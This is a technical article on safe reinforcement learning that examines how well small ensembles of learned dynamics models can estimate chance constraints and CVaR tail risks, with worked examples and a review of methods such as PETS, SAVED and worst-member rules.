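# Small Ensembles and Tail Estimates for Chance Constraints in Safe Reinforcement Learning

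## What do chance constraints and CVaR constraints ask of a learned model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, learns how to act from experience. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward that reflects progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, while a plan is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

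In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must earn as much reward as it can while staying within a limit on harm. The designer defines harm either by marking certain states as unsafe, such as those where the car touches another vehicle, or by attaching a cost to undesirable behaviour and summing it over the episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing the limit, and many well-known algorithms use the one that bounds the average cost. Rare disasters can still occur when the average cost is low, so other methods bound the tail of the cost distribution, using chance constraints or constraints on conditional value at risk (CVaR). Both kinds of constraint require an estimate of what happens in the worst few per cent of cases.

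### Learned dynamics and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that tried every risky action in the real world would cause the damage it is supposed to avoid. Many methods therefore learn a dynamics model, a function that takes the current state and action and predicts the next state or a probability distribution over it. The agent can simulate an episode before acting by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next input. Each simulated episode is called a simulated trajectory, and the share of these trajectories that end in failure is an estimate of the plan's risk.

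These predictions can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) explains with a car. A car accelerated twice with the same force will not reach exactly the same speed both times, because of small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. This randomness in the environment is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. The car's mass, by contrast, is fixed, but the engineer may know only that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. This lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty, which weighing the car would reduce.

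The distinction matters over a whole episode because random disturbances partly cancel, while an error in the estimated mass pushes every prediction in the same direction. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, the total error has standard deviation 10σ. If the same error repeats at every step, it is 100σ. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) represents the gap between model and reality as noise drawn independently at each step. This is convenient for computation, but it treats the error from an unknown mass as if it changed randomly from step to step.

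The usual way to represent both kinds of uncertainty with neural networks follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018). Each network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The training loss is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. A large variance lowers the first term where errors are large but raises the second everywhere, so the predicted variance settles near the actual noise in the data. It therefore captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, and it can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data.

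Chua and colleagues therefore trained several such networks, each on its own random resample of the data, and used their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Such a group of networks is called a deep ensemble, and M is the number of members. Chua and colleagues found M = 5 sufficient in all their experiments, which measured reward and not the frequency of rare failures. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this design, on the reasoning that members converge to the same predictions where data exist and disagree elsewhere.

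If each simulated trajectory uses the same ensemble member from start to finish, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance among trajectories of the same member, averaged over members, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance among the members' averages. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, write the combined prediction of M members as a mixture of their Gaussians, each with weight 1/M.

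Treating the M ensemble members as a sample of plausible models means treating them, at least roughly, as M draws from a Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible dynamics given the data and a prior, which assigns probabilities to those dynamics before any data is seen. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed transitions under that candidate, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

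### Limits on the average and limits on the tail

Assume for the moment that the dynamics are known, so that only aleatoric uncertainty remains. Let C be the total cost of an episode and d the budget. An expected-cost constraint requires that the mean of C be at most d. A chance constraint requires that

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where δ is the permitted probability of violation. With a set of unsafe states in place of a cost, the condition becomes

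P(the state is unsafe at one or more steps of the episode) ≤ δ.

This is a joint constraint because it covers the whole episode. A 0.1% risk at each step becomes a risk of about 9.5% over 100 independent steps.

One can restate the chance constraint in terms of a quantile. The quantile at level δ, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest number z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − δ. The chance constraint holds exactly when this quantile is at most d. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − δ, so that a "95% value at risk" corresponds to δ = 0.05.)

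CVaR is the average cost over the worst δ fraction of outcomes. If q(u) denotes the cost that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed, then

CVaR = (1/δ) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − δ to u = 1.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the same number is the solution of a simple minimisation:

CVaR = the minimum over z of { z + (1/δ) · E[max(C − z, 0)] }.

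Here z is a trial threshold, and the second term penalizes the average amount by which costs exceed it. The function is convex in z, so every local minimum is global, and the smallest z that attains the minimum is the quantile. Replacing the expectation E with an average over sampled costs makes the formula easy to use with simulated trajectories.

A small example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose an episode has ten equally likely outcomes, with costs 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 100, and the budget d is 25. The mean cost is 17, so the expected-cost constraint holds. Two of the ten outcomes exceed 25, so the violation probability is 20%. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 therefore fails, and the 90% quantile is 40. With δ = 0.2 the chance constraint just holds, and the 80% quantile is 15.

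CVaR at δ = 0.2 is the average of the worst fifth, 40 and 100, which is 70. The minimisation gives the same answer. At z = 10 the excesses are 5, 30 and 90; their sum divided by 10 × 0.2 is 62.5, so the total is 72.5. At z = 15 the excesses are 25 and 85, and the total is 15 + 55 = 70. It stays at 70 up to z = 40 and then rises. The chance constraint is satisfied at δ = 0.2, but a requirement that CVaR be at most 25 fails by a wide margin.

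*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which bounds the CVaR of the cost, gives the integral alongside another common formula, the mean of all costs at or above the quantile. The two agree for continuous distributions but can differ for discrete ones, and a handful of predictions always forms a discrete distribution. In the example, the second formula would average 15, 40 and 100 and return about 52 instead of 70. When an outcome straddles the boundary of the tail, the correct calculation counts only the part of its probability that falls inside. At δ = 0.15, the tail includes all of the probability of the cost 100 and half that of the cost 40, so CVaR is (0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 40) / 0.15 = 80. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* describes this general case as a weighted average of the quantile and the losses beyond it.

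CVaR is never smaller than the quantile, so a plan that keeps CVaR within the budget also satisfies the chance constraint at the same δ. A plan can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the CVaR budget, because the chance constraint doesn't depend on the size of violations. If the worst cost in the example rose from 100 to 1,000, the violation probability would still be 20%, but CVaR at δ = 0.2 would rise from 70 to 520.

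A policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint while its worst episodes far exceed the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes per training run, with a cost budget of 25. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, CPO (constrained policy optimization) had a mean cost of 19, within budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes cost 139 on average, more than five times the budget. The other four algorithms exceeded the budget even on average.

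Peng and colleagues estimate that a policy that satisfies the constraint only on average breaks the budget roughly 50% of the time. That is a fair guess for a symmetric cost distribution whose mean is exactly on the budget, but for skewed costs the frequency may be far lower or higher. A constraint on an expectation can still guarantee a chance constraint if the designer chooses the expectation for that purpose. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two formulations. Keeping that expected number below the allowed violation probability δ is therefore sufficient, but often stricter than necessary. A plan with a 2% chance of 50 unsafe steps, and none otherwise, has an expected count of 1 but a violation probability of only 0.02.

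### Three risks that share a name

When the dynamics are uncertain, "the probability of violation" is ambiguous, because each plausible model has its own distribution of costs. Let θ be one plausible model, and let p(θ) be the probability that the plan violates the safety condition if θ is true. The phrase could then refer to at least three different quantities.

The within-model risk is p(θ), which is uncertain because θ is unknown. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) likewise defines the failure probability as a random quantity that varies with the epistemic unknowns. The unsafe-model fraction is the posterior probability that p(θ) exceeds δ. The averaged risk is the posterior mean of p(θ), which is the probability of violation when both sources of uncertainty are included. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*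 (2025) computes the failure probability separately for each setting of the epistemic unknowns, then computes its average and variability across those settings.

Work on reinforcement learning has not always been explicit about whether a risk level refers to models or to episodes. The percentile criterion of Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, reviewed in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), applies the permitted probability to models, so a policy's expected return must reach a target in all but a small fraction of the posterior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) even uses the symbol δ for that fraction. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly defines a CVaR over models by averaging expected returns across the least favourable ones. Yet *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists many algorithms whose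 CVaR protects only against randomness within the environment. A "5% CVaR" may thus refer to the worst 5% of episodes or to the worst 5% of models. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combines the two by taking the CVaR of the total return when both the model and the episode are random.

These quantities require different numbers of models. Estimating the within-model risk takes one model and many simulated trajectories. Estimating the unsafe-model fraction takes many models, because each model counts only once, as safe or unsafe, however often it is simulated. For the averaged risk, a few models are enough if they all predict similar risks, but many are needed if the danger is concentrated in a few unusual ones. The last two quantities also require a probability distribution over models. Badings and colleagues point out that an interval for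 the car's mass, with no information about which values are more likely, does not provide one. A designer who has only the interval can still require safety in the worst case, but cannot set a limit on the unsafe-model fraction or the averaged risk.

### One model in twenty

Suppose a car approaching a stopped vehicle plans to brake late. In plausible models that hold 95% of the posterior probability, the tyres grip well and the car always stops in time. In the models that hold the other 5%, the road is slippery and the car collides with probability 0.9. The collision risk averaged over the models is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, just under a limit of 5%.

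By comparison, a plan to change lanes might have a collision probability of 0.045 under every plausible model, because another driver may pull out unpredictably.

| | Late braking | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Within-model risk | 0.9 in one model of twenty, 0 in the others | 0.045 in every model |
| Fraction of models with risk above 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Averaged risk | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Average within-model risk over the worst 5% of models | 0.9 | 0.045 |

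Both plans satisfy a chance constraint on the averaged risk with δ = 0.05. If the risk must instead be below 5% under every plausible model, the lane change is allowed but late braking is not. The CVaR over the worst 5% of the pooled outcomes from all models is the same for both plans, 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.9, if a collision counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0.

The two plans nonetheless carry different risks. Over 100 episodes with no change of plan, the lane change causes four or five collisions on average, whichever model is true. Late braking most probably causes none, but there is a 5% chance that it causes about 90. A test of the road surface could show which case applies, but no such test would make the other driver predictable.

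The lane change and late braking also differ in how easily a small ensemble can assess them. With enough simulated trajectories, any one member is sufficient to estimate the lane change's 4.5% risk. For late braking, the estimate depends on whether the ensemble includes a slippery-road model. This matters directly for methods such as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which enforces safety jointly over a finite number of sampled dynamics. Even with perfect simulation, averaging the risk over five members drawn from this posterior can only give 0 or a multiple of 18%, never 4.5%.

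## How do current methods turn a few models into a safety constraint?

Most methods that estimate risk from a small ensemble derive from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an algorithm with no safety constraint that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. PETS uses the five networks described earlier, each trained on a bootstrap resample (as many transitions as the original data, drawn with replacement). At every time step, a planner proposes many action sequences, simulates each one 20 times through the ensemble and scores it by its average reward. It then proposes new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

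PETS simulates 20 trajectories per plan with M = 5 models, so K = 4 if each model simulates an equal share. In Chua and colleagues' tests on four simulated control tasks, a single network that predicts a mean and a variance earned almost as much reward as the full ensemble. An average over 20 trajectories can rank plans well without being exact. Enforcing a limit on rare failures requires a more precise estimate, but with 20 trajectories the share that fails can only be a multiple of 5%.

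Later methods kept the networks and added a rule for accepting or rejecting a plan. Four such rules are common. In the table, Cₘ is the cost that member m predicts, C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of Cₘ across members, d is the budget, and λ is a multiplier that the designer sets.

| Rule | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Counting | at most a fraction δ of all M × K simulated trajectories violate the safety condition |
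| Worst member | the largest Cₘ is at most d |
| Mean plus spread | C̄ + λs is at most d |
| CVaR | the average of the worst δN out of N predicted costs, with δN rounded up, is at most d (N is either M or M × K) |

Only counting and CVaR contain δ, and with five members even these two often give the same decision for very different values of it.

### Counting violations

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a chance constraint to PETS by counting simulated violations. It uses five bootstrapped networks to simulate every action sequence several times, and discards the sequence if more than a fraction 1 − β of the simulations violate the constraint, so β is the required probability of safety and δ = 1 − β. The count covers the planning horizon of 10 or 15 steps, not the whole episode.

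Thananjeyan and colleagues set β = 1 in their three simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, and the agent never hit an obstacle in the first 100 training episodes of any of three runs. At β = 1, the rule only checks whether any trajectory simulated with the ensemble failed, so it does not estimate a tail probability, and a risky plan can pass by luck. If a plan has a 5% risk under every ensemble member, 20 independent trajectories all stay safe with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At a 1% risk, the probability is 82%. Even 300 training episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 1%.

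The same algorithm taught a surgical robot to tie a knot while keeping its arm within a centimetre of demonstrated paths. Thananjeyan and colleagues used β = 0.8 because some risk during exploration helped the robot learn within such a tight limit. The robot succeeded in more than 75% of attempts during the first 50 training iterations, with occasional constraint violations, and tied the knot in all 20 trials after training.

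With five members that simulate equally often, β = 0.8 allows a plan even if one member predicts failure in every simulation, as long as the other four predict none. Exactly 20% of the trajectories fail, and the rule discards only plans above 20%. At any β above 0.8 the rule rejects this plan, so δ = 0.19 and δ = 0.001 lead to the same decision.

With five members, the estimated risk of the late-braking plan from the previous section is either zero or at least 18%, so here too the choice between δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 never changes the decision. That choice matters more when all members predict the same random hazard, as in the lane-change example, but with 20 trajectories any δ below 5% still allows no failures.

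Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied β on one navigation task. Lower values led to many more collisions, and at β = 0, where the constraint has no effect, most trials ended in a collision or another failure. Raising β therefore made the agent safer, but the experiment did not test whether a plan accepted at β = 0.9 collides one time in ten.

Other parts of the algorithm also affect how often it violates the constraint. SAVED requires every simulated trajectory to end near a state from which the agent has already completed the task. Without this requirement, its success rate fell sharply in the environments with obstacles. PETS used the same counting rule at β = 1 but lacked this requirement, and it violated the constraint on almost every attempt to trace a figure of eight with the surgical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that PETS's longer planning horizon, 30 steps instead of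 10, made its search unlikely to find any safe sequence.

### Taking the worst member

A designer can also drop the count and require every member to predict safety. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, compute the predicted cost of a plan as

cost = sum over steps t of 0.4ᵗ × max over m of c(state t under member m),

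where c is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The planner keeps only the sequences that satisfy the constraint, which requires c to be 0 at every step. Since no term can be negative, the sum is zero only when every member predicts safety throughout. The discount factor of 0.4 matters only when no candidate passes. The planner then continues with the candidates of lowest predicted cost, and a collision five steps ahead weighs about 1% as much as an immediate one. The agent still acts in such cases, so the rule is not a strict guarantee even within the model.

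Liu and colleagues used four members for one simulated robot and five for another, and trained each on 80% of the data. Each member predicts a single next state with no variance, so the method takes the maximum over only four or five trajectories. A separate classifier, shared by all members, labels the predicted states as safe or unsafe. If it labels an unsafe state as safe, it does so for every member that predicts that state, so disagreement between members does not reveal the error.

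The method caused far fewer violations than two planners that used the same networks but subtracted a penalty for unsafe states from the reward. In the first 10,000 training steps, it had 16 violations on the easier task with the first robot, against 184 and 169 for the alternatives. On the harder task, it had 231, against 746 and 601. These results suggest that filtering out unsafe plans works better than penalizing them. They do not show whether the maximum works better than an average, or whether four members are enough, because Liu and colleagues varied neither.

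This rule has no δ, but it implies a tail level under ideal conditions. Suppose the members and the true dynamics are independent draws from the same posterior. For a fixed plan, the true cost is then equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 costs, so it exceeds all M predictions with probability 1/(M + 1). That is 20% for four members and 17% for five. The designer can reach 5% only by increasing M, because the rule has no other setting that corresponds to a risk level.

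*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the worst-member rule. It requires the expected cost to stay within the budget under each of M sampled dynamics models. Because the rule limits only expected cost, a plan with rare, very costly episodes under every model can still pass if its average cost is low enough.

The risk level in that paper is η, the permitted probability that the safety guarantee itself fails, rather than δ, the permitted probability of violation. It affects only the required number of samples, M, which grows as η shrinks. Once M is fixed, changing η has no effect on which policies pass. The required M can be large, but the paper reports that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. A designer who uses fewer samples than the theorem requires has experimental support for that choice, but can no longer claim the theorem's guarantee at the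 chosen η.

### Adding a multiple of the spread

A third approach uses the members to estimate a mean and a standard deviation, then adds a safety margin. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, apply it to the dynamics instead of the total cost. They train five networks and assume that each component of the true dynamics lies within three standard deviations of the networks' average at every state. They then compute the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure even if the dynamics take the worst values inside this band at every moment. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, and it treats the problem as a game between the controller and an adversary.

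In a simulated pendulum task with 300 training samples, the resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one, unlike the set computed from the average prediction alone. Wang and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot with a payload. The robot left the permitted area from two starting states when its controller ignored the spread, but stayed inside from two nearby states when the controller used the margin. These four runs show that the margin can matter, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

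Wang and colleagues describe the multiplier of three as a tunable parameter, with larger values shrinking the safe set, and do not derive it from a probability. For a Gaussian distribution with known mean and standard deviation, only 0.27% of draws fall outside three standard deviations. Five ensemble members give only rough estimates of both. If the members' predictions and the true value are independent draws from the same Gaussian, the relevant distribution is Student's t with four degrees of freedom, and the true value falls outside the band about 5% of the time, roughly twenty times as often. This figure applies to one component of the dynamics at one state and is not the probability that a whole trajectory fails.

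Among any five numbers, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean (1.8 if one divides by M − 1). A band of three standard deviations therefore always extends past every member, which makes it more cautious than the worst-member rule applied to the same predictions. No member lies in the extra width, so it rests on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If all five members fail to predict the slippery road, their spread is small, and the band is narrow even at three standard deviations.

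Other work states a probability but leaves the multiplier open. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, control a large fleet of vehicles with an ensemble of probabilistic networks. They assume there is a multiplier λ such that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true dynamics stay within λ standard deviations of the mean at every state and in every episode. They then tighten the safety constraint by an amount that grows with the standard deviation. In simulations based on taxi-style trips in Shenzhen, the constraint required vehicles to stay spread out across the city, and the learned policy satisfied it throughout. But the assumption doesn't give a value of λ for a given η, so lowering η from 5% to 1% changes no decision unless the designer also raises λ.

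Gaussian processes, a family of models that compute a posterior over functions directly, do provide such a link. A bound quoted in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the multiplier as

λ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(n/η))),

where B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior guess, γ measures how much the data can reveal about them, and n is the number of state variables. Lowering η from 5% to 1% adds ln 5, about 1.6, to the sum in the inner bracket, so the margin grows. The formula does not involve a number of members, because the model computes its standard deviation exactly. It does not carry over to neural ensembles, whose spread comes from a few training runs.

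Margins of this kind are still used. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods from 2025 and 2026 typically tighten their constraints according to estimated uncertainty, and criticizes this as often too conservative. That criticism concerns reward and exploration. A margin that is larger than necessary at most states can still be too small where all ensemble members share an error.

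### Averaging the worst predictions

CVaR rules average the worst predictions. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) applies one to a robotic insertion task with unknown physical parameters. The planner keeps N possible parameter values, called particles, and simulates each candidate plan once under every particle. It then averages the worst δN of the resulting safety margins, with δN rounded up to a whole number.

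Each particle contributes one trajectory, so this average is taken over both the models and the random noise in each simulation. The robot completed the insertion with δ = 0.1 or lower but not with δ = 0.5. A chance-constrained planner with a 5% limit also failed. It used only the average parameter values, so its 5% did not account for uncertainty about the parameters. The two planners also had different objectives, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the CVaR constraint contributed.

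Adding particles takes little compute because each is a set of parameter values for the same dynamics model, whereas every extra ensemble member is another network to train. With five members, the same formula gives the same result for δ = 0.2, 0.05 or 0.01, because δ × 5 rounds up to 1 and the "average" is just the cost of the worst member. With ten members, this happens at every δ up to 0.1. A 5% CVaR over five or ten members is therefore identical to the worst-member rule. Using the exact fraction instead of rounding up does not change this, since each member carries at least 10% of the probability and the worst one alone covers the 5% tail.

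Rounding up causes a different error at higher levels. In the earlier example with ten equally likely costs, the exact CVaR at δ = 0.15 was 80. Rounding 1.5 outcomes up to 2 understates the risk, because the average of 100 and 40 is only 70.

With several trajectories per member, the designer must also decide whether to average each member's costs before computing CVaR. Suppose that four members each predict costs of 0, 0, 0 and 40 in their four trajectories, while the fifth predicts 30 every time. The members' average costs are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30, so CVaR over members at δ = 0.2 is 30. The worst four of the 20 pooled trajectories all cost 40, so CVaR over trajectories is 40. With a budget of 35, the plan is allowed only if CVaR is taken over members. The exact pooled value is never lower than the value over members, because averaging within a member offsets its worst episodes with better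 ones. Pooling also allows finer distinctions in δ, down to 5% with 20 trajectories, but the added detail reflects only randomness within the five models and doesn't account for models missing from the ensemble.

A CVaR method can represent the tail of the cost distribution with a small ensemble if it does not estimate that tail from the spread across members. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* compares ensembles of 1, 3, 5 and 10 members, which are not dynamics models. It learns the quantiles of the cost distribution by regression, so even one member can represent a 5% tail. The accuracy of that tail depends on the data and the regression.

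### Risk levels outside the ensemble

Some methods state a permitted probability of failure and use an ensemble, but do not use that probability in the ensemble's safety test. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep a system safe for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They learn a barrier function h, positive inside the safe region and negative outside, along with an ensemble of bootstrapped networks in the style of PETS. The planner picks a member at random for each simulated step. It keeps a trajectory only if, under that member, the expected next value of h is at least κ times the current one, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

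The condition contains κ but not δ, so the planner accepts the same trajectories whether the target is 10% or 1%. A member that predicts danger affects a simulated step only if the planner draws it. Kaypak and colleagues use a theorem to get from the condition to a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region. The bound depends on κ, the starting value of h, its variability and the number of steps.

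For example, with ten steps, κ = 1, a starting value close to the maximum of 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, an older bound gives 33% and the refinement for Gaussian noise gives about 8%. The refined bound would support a target of 10% but not 5%. Neither bound depends on the number of ensemble members, because both assume that the barrier condition holds for the real system. The ensemble is used to check that assumption, and the theorem does not cover the case where all members are wrong.

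Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two tasks completely. In the model-based version of their method, an ensemble generates simulated experience for training a new policy, but real episodes decide whether the agent may use it. These episodes come from the old policy, so the algorithm gives each one a weight that reflects how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the new policy's expected cost,

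mean + t × (standard deviation / √n),

where n is the number of real episodes and t is a percentile of Student's t distribution that depends on η. Because an episode ends at its first violation, which costs 1, the expected cost is the failure probability with later failures discounted.

Here the stated level can change the decision. With 20 episodes, a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the limit is 0.158 at η = 5% and 0.185 at η = 1%. If the threshold is 0.17, the policy passes at 5% but fails at 1%. The calculation assumes that the average weighted cost is approximately normal. Berducci and Grosu consider this reasonable for large n, but 20 episodes may be too few when a few of them are heavily weighted. They also warn that a small ensemble can bias policy training. That would make the new policy more likely to fail the test, but it would not change the test's error rate, which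 depends on the real episodes.

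## How well can five or ten independent models estimate a tail?

In the best case for a small ensemble, the M members are independent draws from the correct posterior, the designer fixed the plan before training them, and each member runs enough simulated trajectories that its predicted cost contains no simulation error. Real ensembles fall short of all three conditions, since their members share training data and a planner picks plans that satisfy the constraint under those same members. In the best case, any remaining error comes only from the small number of models.

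Under these assumptions, the members' predictions are an ordinary random sample of size M, and other fields have long had to judge rare events from samples this small. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) study what share of nuclear waste drums exceeds a threshold for hydrogen flow. Measuring a single drum takes more than a month, and engineers may have only about ten measurements. In our setting, a plausible model corresponds to a drum, and the cost it predicts for the plan corresponds to the measurement.

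### Counting unsafe members

Let f be the unsafe-model fraction, the share of the posterior held by models under which the plan breaks its safety limit. Each member is unsafe with probability f, independently of the others, so the number of unsafe members X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = [M! / (x! (M − x)!)] · fˣ · (1 − f)^(M − x).

The plug-in estimate of f is X/M. It is correct on average, but it moves in steps of 1/M, or 20 percentage points with five members and 10 with ten. Its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/M). For f = 5%, this is 9.7 percentage points at M = 5 and 6.9 at M = 10, both larger than f itself.

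The late-braking plan has this f because it is dangerous only in the 5% of models with a slippery road. The chance that an ensemble contains no slippery-road model is 0.95^M, or 77% with five members and 60% with ten. Most ensembles therefore estimate the unsafe-model fraction as zero, and the rest greatly overestimate it.

Now suppose that no member violates the limit. A large f would make M safe predictions in a row an unlikely coincidence, so the result does rule out some values. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which the coincidence has a probability of exactly 5%:

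(1 − f)^M = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

This gives upper bounds of 45% for M = 5 and 26% for M = 10. A plan that all five members consider safe could still be unsafe in nearly half of the plausible models. If one member predicts a violation, the bounds rise to 66% and 39%, found by setting the probability of at most one unsafe member to 5%.

A designer who knows that most candidate plans are safe may find these bounds absurdly pessimistic, and can include that knowledge in the calculation as a prior on f. A uniform prior, which treats every value of f as equally likely, lowers the bounds only to 39% and 24%. A prior concentrated near zero would lower them much further, but most of the assurance would then come from the prior rather than from five safe predictions.

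The same equation shows how many members a given limit requires. To conclude with confidence 1 − η that f is at most δ, after seeing no violation, the designer needs (1 − δ)^M ≤ η, and therefore

M ≥ ln η / ln(1 − δ).

At η = 5%, a 10% limit requires 29 members, a 5% limit requires 59 and a 1% limit requires 299. For small δ, the number is close to 3/δ, so halving δ roughly doubles it. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra members. Moving from 95% to 99% raises the number for a 5% limit from 59 to 90. The formula goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, and according to Blatman and colleagues, the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into reactor safety in the early 1990s.

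Even with 59 members, a plan that is unsafe in only 1% of models, well inside a 5% limit, has a 45% chance of being rejected because it is unsafe in at least one member. The designer can allow one unsafe member instead of none, but then needs 93 members for the same guarantee.

### Where the largest prediction falls

The worst-member rule uses the largest of the M predicted costs, so it matters which quantile of the full distribution of models this largest value represents. Let U be the share of plausible models whose cost lies below it, and assume that the costs vary continuously. U is at most u exactly when all M members fall below the u quantile, so

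P(U ≤ u) = u^M.

The average of U is M/(M + 1), which matches the 1/(M + 1) chance that the true cost exceeds every prediction. The largest of five predictions therefore lies, on average, at the 83% quantile, and the largest of ten at the 91% quantile. Setting u = 0.95 gives the probability that every member falls below the true 95% quantile, which is 77% for five members and 60% for ten. These are the same percentages as before because this is the same event as finding no slippery-road model.

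The largest prediction also varies widely around its average. In nine ensembles out of ten, the largest of five predictions lies between the 55% and 99% quantiles. With ten members, the range is from the 74% to the 99.5% quantile. If the models' costs were normally distributed, the range for five members would be 0.12 to 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. Two engineers using the same procedure with different random draws could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

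This lack of repeatability has long troubled nuclear engineers, who run a simulation code 59 times and compare the largest result with the safety limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticizes this practice because repeated sets of runs can give considerably different maxima. By the formula for U, even with 59 standard normal draws, the maximum ranges from 1.65 to 3.13 in nine cases out of ten. The paper recommends a variant of the binomial test, which counts violations of the limit and ignores their size. This test avoids depending on one extreme value but needs just as many runs.

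Guaranteeing a level also takes more members than reaching it on average. For U to average 95%, M/(M + 1) must reach 0.95, which takes 19 members. In 38% of such ensembles, however, the largest prediction would fall below the true 95% quantile. Reducing that failure rate to 5% takes 59 members, the number given by Wilks' formula.

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticizes Wilks' method for the opposite fault, excessive caution. The method uses one of the sorted predictions as its limit, and because ranks are whole numbers, the actual confidence often exceeds the target. With 92 members, for example, the second-largest prediction gives slightly less than 95% confidence of bounding the 95% quantile, so the designer must use the largest, which gives 99%. With fewer than 59 members, even the largest prediction gives less than 95% confidence. The largest of ten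 predictions is an upper limit for the 95% quantile with only 40% confidence, and the largest of five with only 23%.

The largest of five predictions can bound the median cost from above. All five members fall below the median with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, so the largest prediction exceeds it with 97% confidence. With four members, the confidence would be about 94%, just short of 95%.

### Why CVaR comes out too low

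At δ = 0.05, the plug-in CVaR of an ensemble with up to 20 members is its largest prediction. With five or ten members, that prediction usually falls below the point where the tail begins, although it is meant to estimate the average of the whole tail.

For a standard normal distribution, the 95% quantile is 1.645 and the 5% CVaR is 2.06. The largest of five draws averages 1.16 and the largest of ten averages 1.54, both below the quantile. As an estimate of the CVaR, the largest draw is too low in 91% of five-member ensembles and 82% of ten-member ones. With 20 members, it averages 1.87, which is still below the CVaR.

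The downward bias holds for any distribution and follows from the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) applies that formula to a sample by replacing the expectation with an average over the predictions. For any fixed threshold z, this sample expression equals the full-distribution value on average. Let z* be the threshold that attains the minimum for the full distribution. The sample minimum can never exceed the sample expression at z*, which averages to the true CVaR, so the estimate's average is at most the true CVaR. The bias arises because the minimisation fits the threshold to the sample, and in a small sample that means fitting random variation.

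Skewed costs make the shortfall worse. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the true 5% CVaR is 4.00, but the largest member averages 2.28 at M = 5 and 2.93 at M = 10. The late-braking plan is a more extreme case, with a collision probability that averages 0.9 over the worst 5% of models. An ensemble without a slippery-road model estimates this average as zero. Across many ensembles, the mean estimate is 0.20 with five members and 0.36 with ten.

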